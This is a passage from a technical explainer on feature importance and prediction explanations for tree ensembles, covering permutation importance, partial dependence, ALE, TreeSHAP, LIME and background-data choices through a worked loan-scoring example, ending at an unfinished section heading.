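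Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, measured the effect with five features that had no connection to the outcome. One was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They trained forests on 1,000 cases and repeated the simulation 100 times. All five features received positive importance, and among the categorical ones the score rose with the number of categories. They then made the two-category feature predictive. In classification, it ranked first only once its correlation with the outcome exceeded 0.2. In regression, it had to shift the outcome by more than 0.6 standard deviations of the noise. A lender could easily have a weaker yes-or-no feature that it would still want to know about.

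*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) points out that a many-valued feature also lowers the scores of features with fewer values, because it wins splits that would otherwise have gone to them. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports that the problem extends beyond random forests and affects SHAP values as well as Gini importance, so switching to another kind of tree model or to attributions doesn't avoid it.

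Zhou and Hooker's correction also uses the impurity reduction on cases that the tree did not train on. Chance reductions from training don't carry over to those cases, so the importance of useless features averages zero. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers another correction that takes almost no longer than the ordinary calculation.

Permutation importance has a milder version of the problem. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) ran 1,000 simulations with 120 cases each and found that useless features scored close to zero on average, however many categories they had. But the scores varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so it could look important or harmful by chance in any single analysis. Bootstrapping shows how much a feature's score varies.

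### How correlated features share or hide importance

Suppose the lender's table contains the high-debt column twice. If the training algorithm picks between the copies at random, each gets about half of the gain. If it always takes the first copy, that one gets all of it and the other looks useless. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) calls this masking. Features that are merely correlated behave similarly, and a small change in the data can change which one ranks higher.

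Permutation importance can shrink even more. If half the trees use each copy, the formula becomes 2M + 2D₁H + 2D₂H. Shuffling one copy makes a quarter of the predictions wrong by 2 points, so the error rises by only 1. Each copy now ranks below missed payments, which still scores 2, so a team that drops every feature scoring under 2 would lose debt entirely. Shuffling both copies together, in the same order, gives a score of 4 again. Grouping strongly correlated columns before shuffling is therefore sensible.

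### Partial dependence and individual curves

A ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions. The usual tool for that is partial dependence, which Friedman proposed in the same 2001 paper as gradient boosting. The program picks a value v, writes it into the feature's column for every case, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of case i)

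It repeats this for a grid of values and joins the averages into a curve. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve skips the averaging and follows one case:

ICE_i(v) = f(v, other features of case i)

The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. For high debt in the loan example there are only four different ones:

| Applicants | Score with low debt | Score with high debt | Rise |
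|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, long history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No missed payments, short history | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments, long history | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed payments, short history | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average again hides the difference between 0 and 4. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE plots to address this problem, and also suggested a centred version in which every curve starts from the same height. Centring removes the 2-point gap that missed payments cause and leaves two groups of curves, one flat and one rising by 4. If the centred curves coincide, the feature has no interactions over that range and the average is a fair summary. If they diverge, colouring them by another feature, here credit history, can show which interaction is responsible.

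### Predictions for cases that cannot exist

Both shuffling and partial dependence create new rows by changing one column and leaving the rest. When features are correlated, some of those rows describe cases that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The scikit-learn documentation warns that partial dependence and ICE plots use "absurd data points" when features are correlated.

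In the loan example, if high debt and a short history always occur together, the three formulas below fit every real applicant equally well. Similarly, an EBM could divide the points between the two features in several ways.

| Model | Partial dependence, low to high debt | Permutation importance of debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2M + 4DH | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 2M + 4D | 1 to 5 | 8 |
| 2M + 4H | 3 to 3 | 0 |

All the differences come from applicants with only one of the two features, who don't exist. The numbers describe the formulas correctly, since the third formula does ignore debt, but they are useless as evidence about borrowers. In a trained ensemble, the predictions for such applicants depend on which splits the algorithm happened to choose. One response is to report a feature's importance as a range over all models that predict about equally well. For debt, that range would run at least from 0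 to 8.

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this distorts rankings when features are only partly correlated. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients, five of which were 1, and used 2,000 cases in each of 50 runs. With independent features, forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When two of the five equal features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly, because the straight line it fitted was also correct where there was no data.

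Their explanation for forests is geometric. If two features rise together, the training cases lie along a diagonal, and shuffling one of them moves cases into the empty corners. A leaf that extends into a corner takes its value from training cases at one end of the diagonal or the other, so the prediction jumps even when the shuffled feature has no effect of its own.

How extreme the predictions get depends on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, the share of land zoned for large lots had a permutation importance of about 220, though the variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72 by one method and 54 by another, so the remedies can give very different results. The random forest's importances changed much less. A forest averages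 training outcomes, so it can't predict a price outside their range, which limits the distortion. But Hooker and Mentch's simulation shows that errors inside that range are enough to distort a ranking.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed one such remedy, conditional permutation, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. It groups cases that have similar values on the correlated features and shuffles the feature's values only within each group, so a retired person's age, for instance, goes to another retired person. Another remedy is to drop the feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls.

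Both remedies instead measure what a feature adds to the others, so in the table with two copies of the debt column, each copy would score zero. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show that in a linear model with two features whose correlation is ρ, conditional importance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, a feature keeps 19% of its score and can fall behind one with a much smaller coefficient. Hooker and Mentch still prefer these measures, but Zhu and Apley consider the underestimate as serious as the extrapolation.

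The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular use than in general. A hospital deciding whether it can stop running a blood test needs to know what the test adds, so it should retrain the model without it. In Hooker and Mentch's bike rental data, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but low after retraining, presumably because other columns carry much of the same information. An auditor checking whether an existing model uses a forbidden feature needs to examine that model rather than a retrained one. A conditional score near zero would be false reassurance, since the model may rely heavily on a column that others could replace.

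### Accumulated local effects

A simple way to keep impossible cases out of an effect curve is to average the predictions only for real cases whose feature value is close to v. But this also mixes in the effects of correlated features. If the model is x₁ + x₂² and the two features rise together, the curve for x₁ will include the rise due to x₂.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, solved this by averaging changes in the prediction over short steps. The result is an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve. The program computes it as follows:

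1. It sorts the feature's values into bins that hold about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in a bin, it gets two predictions, one with the feature at the bin's upper edge and one at its lower edge. The other features keep their real values.
3. It averages the differences within each bin.
4. It adds up these averages from the lowest bin to the highest.
5. It shifts the whole curve so that its average over the cases is zero.

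In symbols, with z_k as the upper edge of bin k and n_k as the number of cases in it:

ALE(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) × Σ_i [f(z_k, others_i) − f(z_(k−1), others_i)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the bins up to the one that contains v, and the inner sum runs over the cases in bin k. If the average differences in three bins are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and the centred curve has the values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.

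Each case's value is shifted only to the edges of its own bin, so it stays near the data. Both predictions for a case use the same values of the other features, so anything those features add separately cancels out in the difference. For the model x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term cancels, which leaves the correct straight line for x₁.

Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves to 200 cases generated from that formula, with the two features almost equal in every case. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values because it relied on the tree's predictions for low x₁ and high x₂, where there was no data. The ALE curve stayed close to the truth. ALE also needs only two predictions per case, however fine the bins. Partial dependence needs one per case for every grid point, which is 25 times as many with 50 points.

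ALE curves can also hide interactions. In the original loan example, with independent features, the ALE curve for high debt rises by 2 points, as partial dependence does, without showing that the real rise is either 0 or 4. Apley's second-order version, for pairs of features, would reveal the interaction. When features are correlated as well as interacting, it is unclear what even a one-feature curve means. For the model x₁ × x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, partial dependence is flat while the ALE curve is a parabola, ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley does not claim that either is right and advises against reading such curves without the pair plot.

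The method helps less with yes-or-no features. If debt is recorded only as low or high, the program still has to switch applicants from one value to the other, which may create combinations of features that no real applicant has. For numeric features, wide bins cause a milder version of this problem, while narrow bins contain few cases and make the curve jagged. Each part of the curve also comes from different cases, so the rise from age 20 to age 70 adds up small steps for people of every age in between and doesn't forecast what would happen to one person who aged 50 years.

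Researchers have also tried to turn ALE into a ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from ALE differences. On simulated data with correlated features, one score ranked the features wrongly, and the other treated the correlated pair as independent. Zhu and Apley instead follow the differences along paths through the data. In their tests, the rankings matched those of permutation and Shapley methods when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it didn't.

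### Morris sensitivity analysis and the toolkits

InterpretML's blackbox explainers include partial dependence but not permutation importance, ICE or ALE. According to InterpretML's *PartialDependence* page, it computes partial dependence at only 10 grid points by default, so it can miss a sharp step between two of them. scikit-learn provides permutation importance, partial dependence and ICE. PiML takes permutation importance and partial dependence from scikit-learn and adds ALE. Alibi returns partial dependence and ICE values together, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.partial_dependence* page, and has its own ALE module. An InterpretML user with strongly correlated features therefore needs a second package for ALE.

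InterpretML can rank features with Morris sensitivity analysis, a technique from engineering. The program picks a starting point, moves one input by a set step, records the change in the prediction, and goes on to the next input. It repeats this from several starting points, then reports the average size of the changes and their standard deviation for each feature. According to UQpy's *Morris method* page, a large average with a small deviation means a steady effect, while a large deviation means that the effect depends on the inputs' starting values.

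In the loan example, changing M always moves the score by 2, so M has an average of 2 and a deviation of 0. Changing D moves the score by either 0 or 4, which gives an average of 2 and a deviation of 2, and the same is true of H. The averages alone would rank all three features equally. The deviations show that the effects of D and H vary from case to case, which neither a partial dependence curve nor a permutation score reveals.

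For a numeric feature, a large deviation is harder to interpret. InterpretML's *Morris Sensitivity Analysis* page notes that the method can't separate interactions from curved effects, and recommends it for screening inputs before further analysis. The method's advantage is speed. With 30 features and 10 starting points, it needs 310 predictions, while shuffling each of 30 columns once for 1,000 cases needs 30,000. Tree ensembles usually predict so quickly that this saving matters little. The method also suits them poorly. Their predictions are flat between thresholds, so the result depends on whether a step crosses one. Zhu and Apley consider measures of this type problematic for models fitted to data. The method changes inputs independently, so it can also test impossible cases.

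### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the question and then on how strongly the features are correlated, so a modeller should check the correlations before drawing curves.

| Question | Method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which features helped the trees fit the training data? | Total gain | Use a corrected version if some features have many more values than others |
| Which features does this model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance on test cases | Shuffle strongly correlated features as a group |
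| Could we do without this feature? | Retraining without it | The result describes the new model |
| How do predictions change with a feature that is nearly independent of the rest? | Partial dependence with ICE curves | Don't report the average alone if the centred curves differ |
| How do they change with a numeric feature that is strongly correlated with others? | ALE | Try several bin widths and look at pair plots |
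| Which of many inputs deserve a closer look when each prediction is slow? | Morris | Treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate |

Split count is not a good way to answer any of these questions and is best left out. If the ICE curves diverge, the modeller should plot the feature jointly with the one it interacts with, or draw separate curves for groups in which the effect is similar. The lender, for example, would draw one debt curve for applicants with a short history and another for those with a long one.

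## Explaining a single prediction

Even separate debt curves for applicants with short and long histories describe only groups. A lender who turns down one applicant has to explain that applicant's score, usually with feature attributions. These start from a base value, normally the average prediction, and assign each feature a number of points so that the base value and the points add up to the prediction. In the loan example, the applicant with all three features scores 6 and the average is 2, so the attributions must add up to 4.

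### The path method

The simplest way to divide it is to follow the applicant down each tree. Each node has an average, the mean value of the training cases that reached it. This average changes as the applicant moves from node to node, and the path method credits each change to the feature that the split tests. In the payments tree, the average is 1 at the top and 2 in the applicant's leaf, so missed payments get +1. In the debt tree, the average rises from 1 at the top to 2 among applicants with high debt, then to 4 in the leaf for those who also have a short history, so debt gets +1 and history gets +2.

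*Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) extended this idea from numeric outcomes to classes by tracking the share of training cases in a class. Its example uses ten iris flowers and a forest of two trees. For one flower, the forest starts from a probability of 0.5 that the species is virginica. Petal length subtracts 0.625 and sepal width adds 0.125, which leaves a prediction of 0. The Python package treeinterpreter produces the same kind of breakdown for scikit-learn's trees and forests.

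The method's weakness is that credit depends on the order of the splits. If the debt tree tested history first, every score would stay the same, but history would get +1 and debt +2. Splits near the bottom of a tree get more credit than splits near the top, and the gap widens with depth. Suppose an applicant gets 16 points only if four independent features are all present, and each feature is present in half of applicants. The average scores along the path are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the four features get 1, 2, 4 and 8 points even though they are equally important.

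A worse fault, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues describe in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, is that a feature's credit can fall when the model depends on it more. Suppose the lender adds 1 point to the debt tree's output when the history is short. The training algorithm would now test history first, and the averages along the path would be 1.5, 3 and 5. History's credit would drop from 2 to 1.5 even though history matters more.

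The bias shrinks in large ensembles because different trees test the features in different orders. If half the trees in a forest tested debt first and half history first, each feature would get 1.5 on average. SHAP still offers the path method as a fast approximation, with a warning that the method puts too much weight on lower splits.

### Shapley values

Shapley values remove the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. For a prediction, the players are the features. The calculation reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each new one changes the average score of the cases that match what is known so far:

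| Known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 |
| High debt | 3 |
| Short history | 3 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 4 |
| Missed payments and short history | 4 |
| High debt and short history | 5 |
| All three | 6 |

Revealing missed payments adds 1 point regardless of what is already known. Revealing high debt adds 1 point if history is unknown and 2 points if it is known. Debt comes before history in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5, and history's is also 1.5. The three values, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, add up to the required 4.

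In general, with d features and v(S) as the average prediction when the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For debt, the four sets are the empty set, M, H, and M with H. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the weighted sum is again 1.5.

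Lundberg and colleagues justify using Shapley values with a theorem. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when its effect on v grows. The path method lacks the last property. In the example with the extra point for a short history, history's Shapley value rises from 1.5 to 2.

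However, the theorem does not specify how to choose v. The choice is largely uncontroversial when features are independent, as in this example, but when they are correlated, there are several reasonable ways to average over the unknown features. Each gives different Shapley values with the same three properties.

### How TreeSHAP works

Each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets. With 30 features there are more than a billion, so computing the formula directly is impractical. TreeSHAP gets the same result by working through the leaves of each tree.

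For a given set of known features, a leaf adds its value to the average, multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it leads away. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that took that branch. Features that aren't on the path make no difference. The algorithm uses this structure as follows:

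1. It goes down both branches of every split and keeps a list of the features on the current path, each with its known factor and its unknown factor.
2. It also keeps one running total for each possible number of known features. Each total combines all the sets of that size. It doesn't need the individual sets, because the Shapley weights depend only on size.
3. At each new feature, it updates every total to allow for the feature being known or unknown. If the feature is already on the path, it removes the earlier entry and combines the factors.
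4. At a leaf, it takes one feature at a time out of the totals. It multiplies the leaf's value by the difference between that feature's two factors and by the weighted sum of the remaining totals, and adds the result to the feature's attribution.

For example, at the leaf worth 4 in the debt tree, debt and history each have a factor of 1 when known and 0.5 when unknown. Taking out debt leaves only history, whose factor averages 0.75 across the two cases. Debt therefore gets 4 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.75 = 1.5 from this leaf. The other two leaves are worth 0, so they add nothing.

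A path with six features has 64 sets of features but only seven possible set sizes, which is why the number of steps falls so sharply. The number of steps grows with T × L × D² for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million steps for one applicant. Trying every set of 30 features would take about a thousand trillion steps. The number of steps is polynomial in depth only if the number of leaves is fixed, because each extra level doubles the leaves of a full tree.

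This path-dependent version of the algorithm handles unknown factors using the counts of training cases stored in the trees. The interventional version instead compares the applicant with cases from a background dataset, one at a time, and follows every path that a mixture of the two cases could take. At each leaf, it needs only the number of features on which the two cases differ and how many of those have the applicant's value. It then averages the results over the background cases, so its running time grows in proportion to their number.

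### Interaction values

A debt attribution of 1.5 mixes the effect of debt alone with part of its interaction with history. Lundberg and colleagues separate them with SHAP interaction values. For two features, the calculation takes the change in v from revealing both and subtracts the changes from revealing each one alone. For debt and history, this is (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 1. It averages this quantity over sets of the other features and gives half to each member of the pair:

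| | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Short history | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to 4. The method takes more computation because TreeSHAP has to run twice for each feature, once with the feature known and once with it unknown. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting main effects and interactions separately, because the usual single number doesn't show which of the two produced it.

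### What would change the prediction

An attribution doesn't show how the score would change if the applicant changed. An applicant whose only risk feature is high debt has a score of 0, and paying off the debt would leave it at 0, yet debt's Shapley value is +0.5. Debt alone adds 1, and its half of the interaction subtracts 0.5. For the applicant with all three features, debt's Shapley value is 1.5, but paying off the debt would lower the score by 4.

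A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Suppose a lender declines scores above 3. An applicant with debt, a short credit history and missed payments could get a loan by paying off the debt or by building a longer history, but clearing the record of missed payments would lower the score only to 4. *Explaining Predictions from Tree-based Boosting Ensembles* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) describes an earlier search method for random forests. For each tree that voted against the applicant, the method moves the applicant's values just past the thresholds needed to reach a favourable leaf, then runs each altered set of values through the whole forest. Of the sets that reverse the decision, it keeps the one closest to the original. The search is slow, and it doesn't carry over easily to gradient boosting, where a single tree doesn't vote for or against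 an applicant.

A rule can show how much an applicant's features could change without affecting the decision. *LionForests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2019) builds such a rule from the paths the applicant takes through a random forest. It looks for a small set of features, with a range of values for each, that keeps more than half of the trees voting the same way.

### Faster algorithms

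TreeSHAP can still be slow for deep trees and large tables, so researchers have kept improving it. Woodelf, the algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), computes Shapley values, interaction values and related measures with one procedure. Its computation per case grows with depth rather than depth squared, but it needs a preparation step that becomes impractical for deep trees. Linear TreeSHAP rewrites TreeSHAP's running totals as a polynomial. On one of the text-classification models in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), Linear TreeSHAP took 87 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 1,707 for TreeSHAP, but it can lose numerical accuracy.

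*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) avoids most of these problems. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p. Revealing debt then adds 1 + p points on average, since it adds 1 if history is unknown and 2 if history is known. Averaging 1 + p over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1.5, the Shapley value. In a larger tree the expression is a longer polynomial, but a standard integration method can compute its average from its values at a few fixed points. In the paper's tests, eight points gave all the precision that the output format can hold, even for very deep trees.

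On 12 XGBoost models, the new method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP for Shapley values on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84 times, and the median for pairwise interactions was 12.86 times. Explaining 1,000 images with a model of 10,000 trees took 5.6 seconds, compared with 51.8 for TreeSHAP. On graphics processors, the new method was also faster for Shapley values, but it was slower for interactions on 3 of 11 models. It was also more accurate. On trees deeper than 32 levels, rounding errors in TreeSHAP grew until the attributions no longer added up to the prediction, while the new method stayed stable.

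XGBoost adopted the algorithm in version 3.3.0, released in June 2026. SHAP passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so SHAP users get the faster method by upgrading XGBoost. But the new algorithm computes only the path-dependent version, which still has the same faults.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

A model-agnostic method is the only option when the user can't reach the trees, for instance because a supplier provides only predictions. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, works in four steps:

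1. It creates artificial cases by randomly changing the applicant's feature values.
2. It gets the ensemble's prediction for each of them.
3. It gives more weight to cases that are closer to the applicant.
4. It fits a weighted linear regression, usually limited to a few features, and reports the coefficients.

The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. In the loan example, suppose each changed feature multiplies a case's weight by w. The coefficient for missed payments is always 2, but the coefficient for debt is 4/(1 + w). With equal weights (w = 1) it is 2, the average effect of debt among all applicants. With w = 0.5 it is 2.67, and as w approaches 0 it approaches 4, the effect for this applicant. No setting is correct in general, so the user has to decide how local the explanation should be.

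LIME has two sources of error. The artificial cases are random, so another run can give different coefficients. Even with unlimited cases, a straight line can't reproduce an interaction. At w = 0.5, the line predicts 5.56 for an applicant who scores 6. More generally, Lucic and colleagues write that a local approximation always has some error and may represent the model badly, especially away from the case it was fitted to.

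KernelSHAP also fits a regression, but its target is the Shapley value. Each row of the regression is a set of known features, and its outcome is v(S). The fit has to add up exactly to the prediction, and a set of size |S| gets the weight:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the sets gives exact Shapley values. The loan example has six sets besides the empty and full ones, and the regression on them gives 1, 1.5 and 1.5. With many features, the weights favour very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see.

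In practice KernelSHAP has to sample the sets, which makes its values noisy. It is also slow, because explaining one applicant with 2,000 sets and 100 background cases takes 200,000 predictions. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need years of processor time to match their results with little noise, even on their smallest dataset. A correct total doesn't show that the attributions are accurate, because the regression forces them to add up even when the individual values are wrong.

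Newer estimators reduce the noise. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists versions of KernelSHAP that choose the sets more efficiently, and methods that fit a second model to v and then extract the Shapley values from it. These are unnecessary for an ordinary forest or boosted model, where TreeSHAP is faster and its only sampling error comes from the choice of background data.

### Background data

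The background data decide what the explanation compares the applicant with. For the applicant with all three features, three reasonable choices give three different explanations of the same score:

| Background data | Base value | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Applicants with none of the three features | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
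| Applicants with high debt | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 6. The last row gives debt no points because everyone in the comparison has high debt. SHAP checks by default that attributions add up to the prediction, which can reveal software errors, but all three rows would pass. An explanation therefore needs to include its comparison group. A declined applicant may want to know how they differ from people who got loans, while a model developer is more likely to want a comparison with the average over all customers.

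*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which also tested several versions with fraud analysts, describes other choices that don't use real cases. One is to set unknown features to zero or to their means. This is fast, but the attributions are very sensitive to the fixed values used. Another is to draw unknown features evenly from their whole range, which makes rare values as common as ordinary ones.

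The number of background cases also matters. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000, but Liu and colleagues found that the package used no more than 100. They measured main effects and interactions with boosted models on 96 datasets. With 100 background cases, at least one important effect differed from its full-data value by more than 30% on 9 datasets, and with 50 cases this happened on 18. They advise comparing results from 100 and 200 cases and using more if they disagree.

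### Log odds or probability

For a yes-or-no outcome, the user also chooses a scale, which affects more than the units. Suppose the lender subtracts 3 from the score and treats the result as the log odds of default. The base value becomes −1, and the applicant with all three features has log odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. The attributions are still 1, 1.5 and 1.5 in log odds, so missed payments account for 25% of the total.

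Shapley values for the probability start from the average probability, 0.33. Missed payments get 0.11 and the other two features get 0.26 each, so missed payments' share of the total attribution falls to 18%. Converting the log-odds attributions one at a time cannot produce these numbers. Even the base values differ, since log odds of −1 convert to a probability of 0.27.

Lundberg and colleagues found no simple exact way to adjust TreeSHAP's values for such a conversion, so their software uses an approximation. For each background case, it rescales the log-odds contributions to add up to the difference in probability. In this example, that gives 0.14 for missed payments and 0.24 for each of the other features. Log odds are better for checking the model because the calculation is exact. Probabilities are easier to explain to an applicant, but small differences between features on that scale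 aren't reliable.

### True to the model or true to the data

The most disputed choice is how to fill in unknown features that are correlated with known ones. The interventional version draws their values from the background data, ignoring the known values. The conditional version draws only from cases that match the known values. If an applicant's age is known to be 70 and their income is unknown, the interventional version may combine that age with a student's income, while the conditional version uses the incomes of other 70-year-olds.

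Suppose the lender's table includes an exact copy of the missed-payments column, which the model doesn't use. The interventional version gives the original 1 point and the copy 0, because changing the copy never changes a prediction. The conditional version gives each of them 0.5. Knowing either column reveals the other, so whichever comes first in an order gets the whole point.

The difference also affects models that agree on every real case. If high debt and a short history always occur together, in half of all applicants, the three formulas from the previous section give every real applicant the same score. For an applicant with both features, the attributions are:

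| Model | Interventional: debt, history | Conditional: debt, history |
|---|---|---|
| 2M + 4DH | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2M + 4D | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2M + 4H | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Researchers describe the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". The interventional values show which formula the lender is using, but they rely on scores for applicants who can't exist. The conditional values don't use such scores, but they can't show that the second formula never uses history.

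Liu and colleagues prefer the interventional version, following a causal argument by Dominik Janzing and colleagues. A model's inputs cause its output, so testing what an input does means changing it while holding the others fixed. Correlations between the inputs are a property of the population, not of the model. Liu and colleagues add that a model's behaviour outside the data can be worth knowing, but that interventional values are unreliable evidence about the real world because they depend on extrapolation.

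The conditional version is also hard to apply in practice because it requires the distribution of the unknown features for every set of known ones. In a table with 30 columns, few cases match an applicant on more than a handful, so software has to estimate these distributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, for example, gave more weight to cases that resembled the applicant. The even split between the two copies holds for exact conditional values, but an estimate may not reproduce it.

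The interventional version is the better default for explaining a decision to an applicant or finding a fault in a model, since a column that the model doesn't use can't be the reason for its output. The conditional version suits questions such as which measurements carry information about a patient's risk. It can also give credit to a forbidden feature that isn't an input to the model, if other columns reveal it. That credit may help an auditor spot indirect discrimination, but it isn't proof that the model uses the feature.

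### Where path-dependent TreeSHAP stands

The path-dependent version is the most widely used, according to Wettenstein and colleagues, partly because it is fast and needs no background data. Since version 0.47, SHAP has used it whenever the user doesn't supply background data. It is also the default in shapiq, a package for computing interactions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes path-dependent TreeSHAP as a conditional expectation, while Lundberg and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the interventional version. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that it can differ from both when the trees use correlated features, because it depends on the structure of the trees as well as on their predictions. In the copied-column example, it gives the original column 1 and the copy 0, as the interventional version does, because no tree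 splits on the copy.

The correlated population from the section on purification shows how. There, 40% of applicants have both high debt and a short history, and 10% have each one alone. For an applicant with both, the debt tree's contribution divides as follows:

| Version | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Conditional | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests debt first | 1.8 | 0.6 |
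| Path-dependent, tree tests history first | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The two trees give every applicant the same score, and debt and history have identical roles. The gap comes from the stored counts. When only debt is known, the tree that tests debt first uses the share of high-debt applicants who have a short history (80%), as the conditional version would. When only history is known, it uses the share of all applicants who have high debt (50%), as the interventional version would. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the features on a path are independent of the rest.

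When Liu and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.3, larger samples didn't reduce the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP, measured against the interventional values. On 33 of the 96 real datasets, path-dependent TreeSHAP misestimated at least one important effect by more than 30%. The interventional calculation did so on 9, even with only 100 background cases.

Speed is now a weaker reason to use SHAP's path-dependent version. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, goes through the background data once and reuses the result for every case it explains. With 20 trees of depth five, 8,000 background cases and 8,000 cases to explain, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 295 seconds for SHAP's interventional version and 0.09 seconds for the path-dependent one. The computation it needs grows quickly with tree depth, so it best suits boosted models with shallow trees. SHAP users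 can avoid the path-dependent version by passing background data to `TreeExplainer`, and this is worth doing if the features are correlated and the run time is acceptable.

### Reading one prediction from an EBM

Explaining an Explainable Boosting Machine's prediction requires none of these choices, because there are no unknown features to fill in and no sets to sample. InterpretML draws the applicant's value from each of the model's tables as a bar. The applicant with all three features gets four bars of +1, one for each feature and one for the pair of debt and history.

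The bars agree with the interaction values above, where the two halves of the interaction also add up to 1. When features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of each pair effect involving it, so the EBM's four terms become 1, 1.5 and 1.5. This gives the reader one number per feature, but no longer shows that debt and history matter more in combination.

An EBM also has a comparison population, a scale and a way of dividing credit between correlated features, but these are part of the model, so everyone who explains the same prediction from the same EBM will get the same bars. Two people who run SHAP on the same ensemble may get different ones.

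## Combining single explanations into a view of the whole model

A lender who explains a model's predictions for 10,000 applicants with 30 features each gets 300,000 attributions. That is too many to read, so toolkits summarize them, and each kind of summary hides some of the differences between applicants.

### Ranking features by mean absolute attribution

The usual compromise ignores the sign of each attribution and averages its size over all cases:

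importance of feature j = (1/n) × Σ |φ_ij|

Here φ_ij is the Shapley value of feature j for case i. Without the absolute value, positive and negative attributions would cancel out. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, point out that both SHAP and InterpretML offer this ranking, although it uses attributions designed to explain single predictions.

In the loan example, missed payments always get +1 or −1. The other two attributions depend on the combination of debt and history:

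| Applicant has | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and short history | ±1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| High debt only | ±1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Short history only | ±1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Neither | ±1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three features average 1.0, so their bars are the same length even though the model uses them differently. Missed payments matter equally for everyone, while the effects of debt and history depend largely on each other, and each can count for 0.5 or 1.5 points. A feature that moves 1% of predictions by 100 points and has no effect on the rest would also average 1.0.

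### How developers use the ranking

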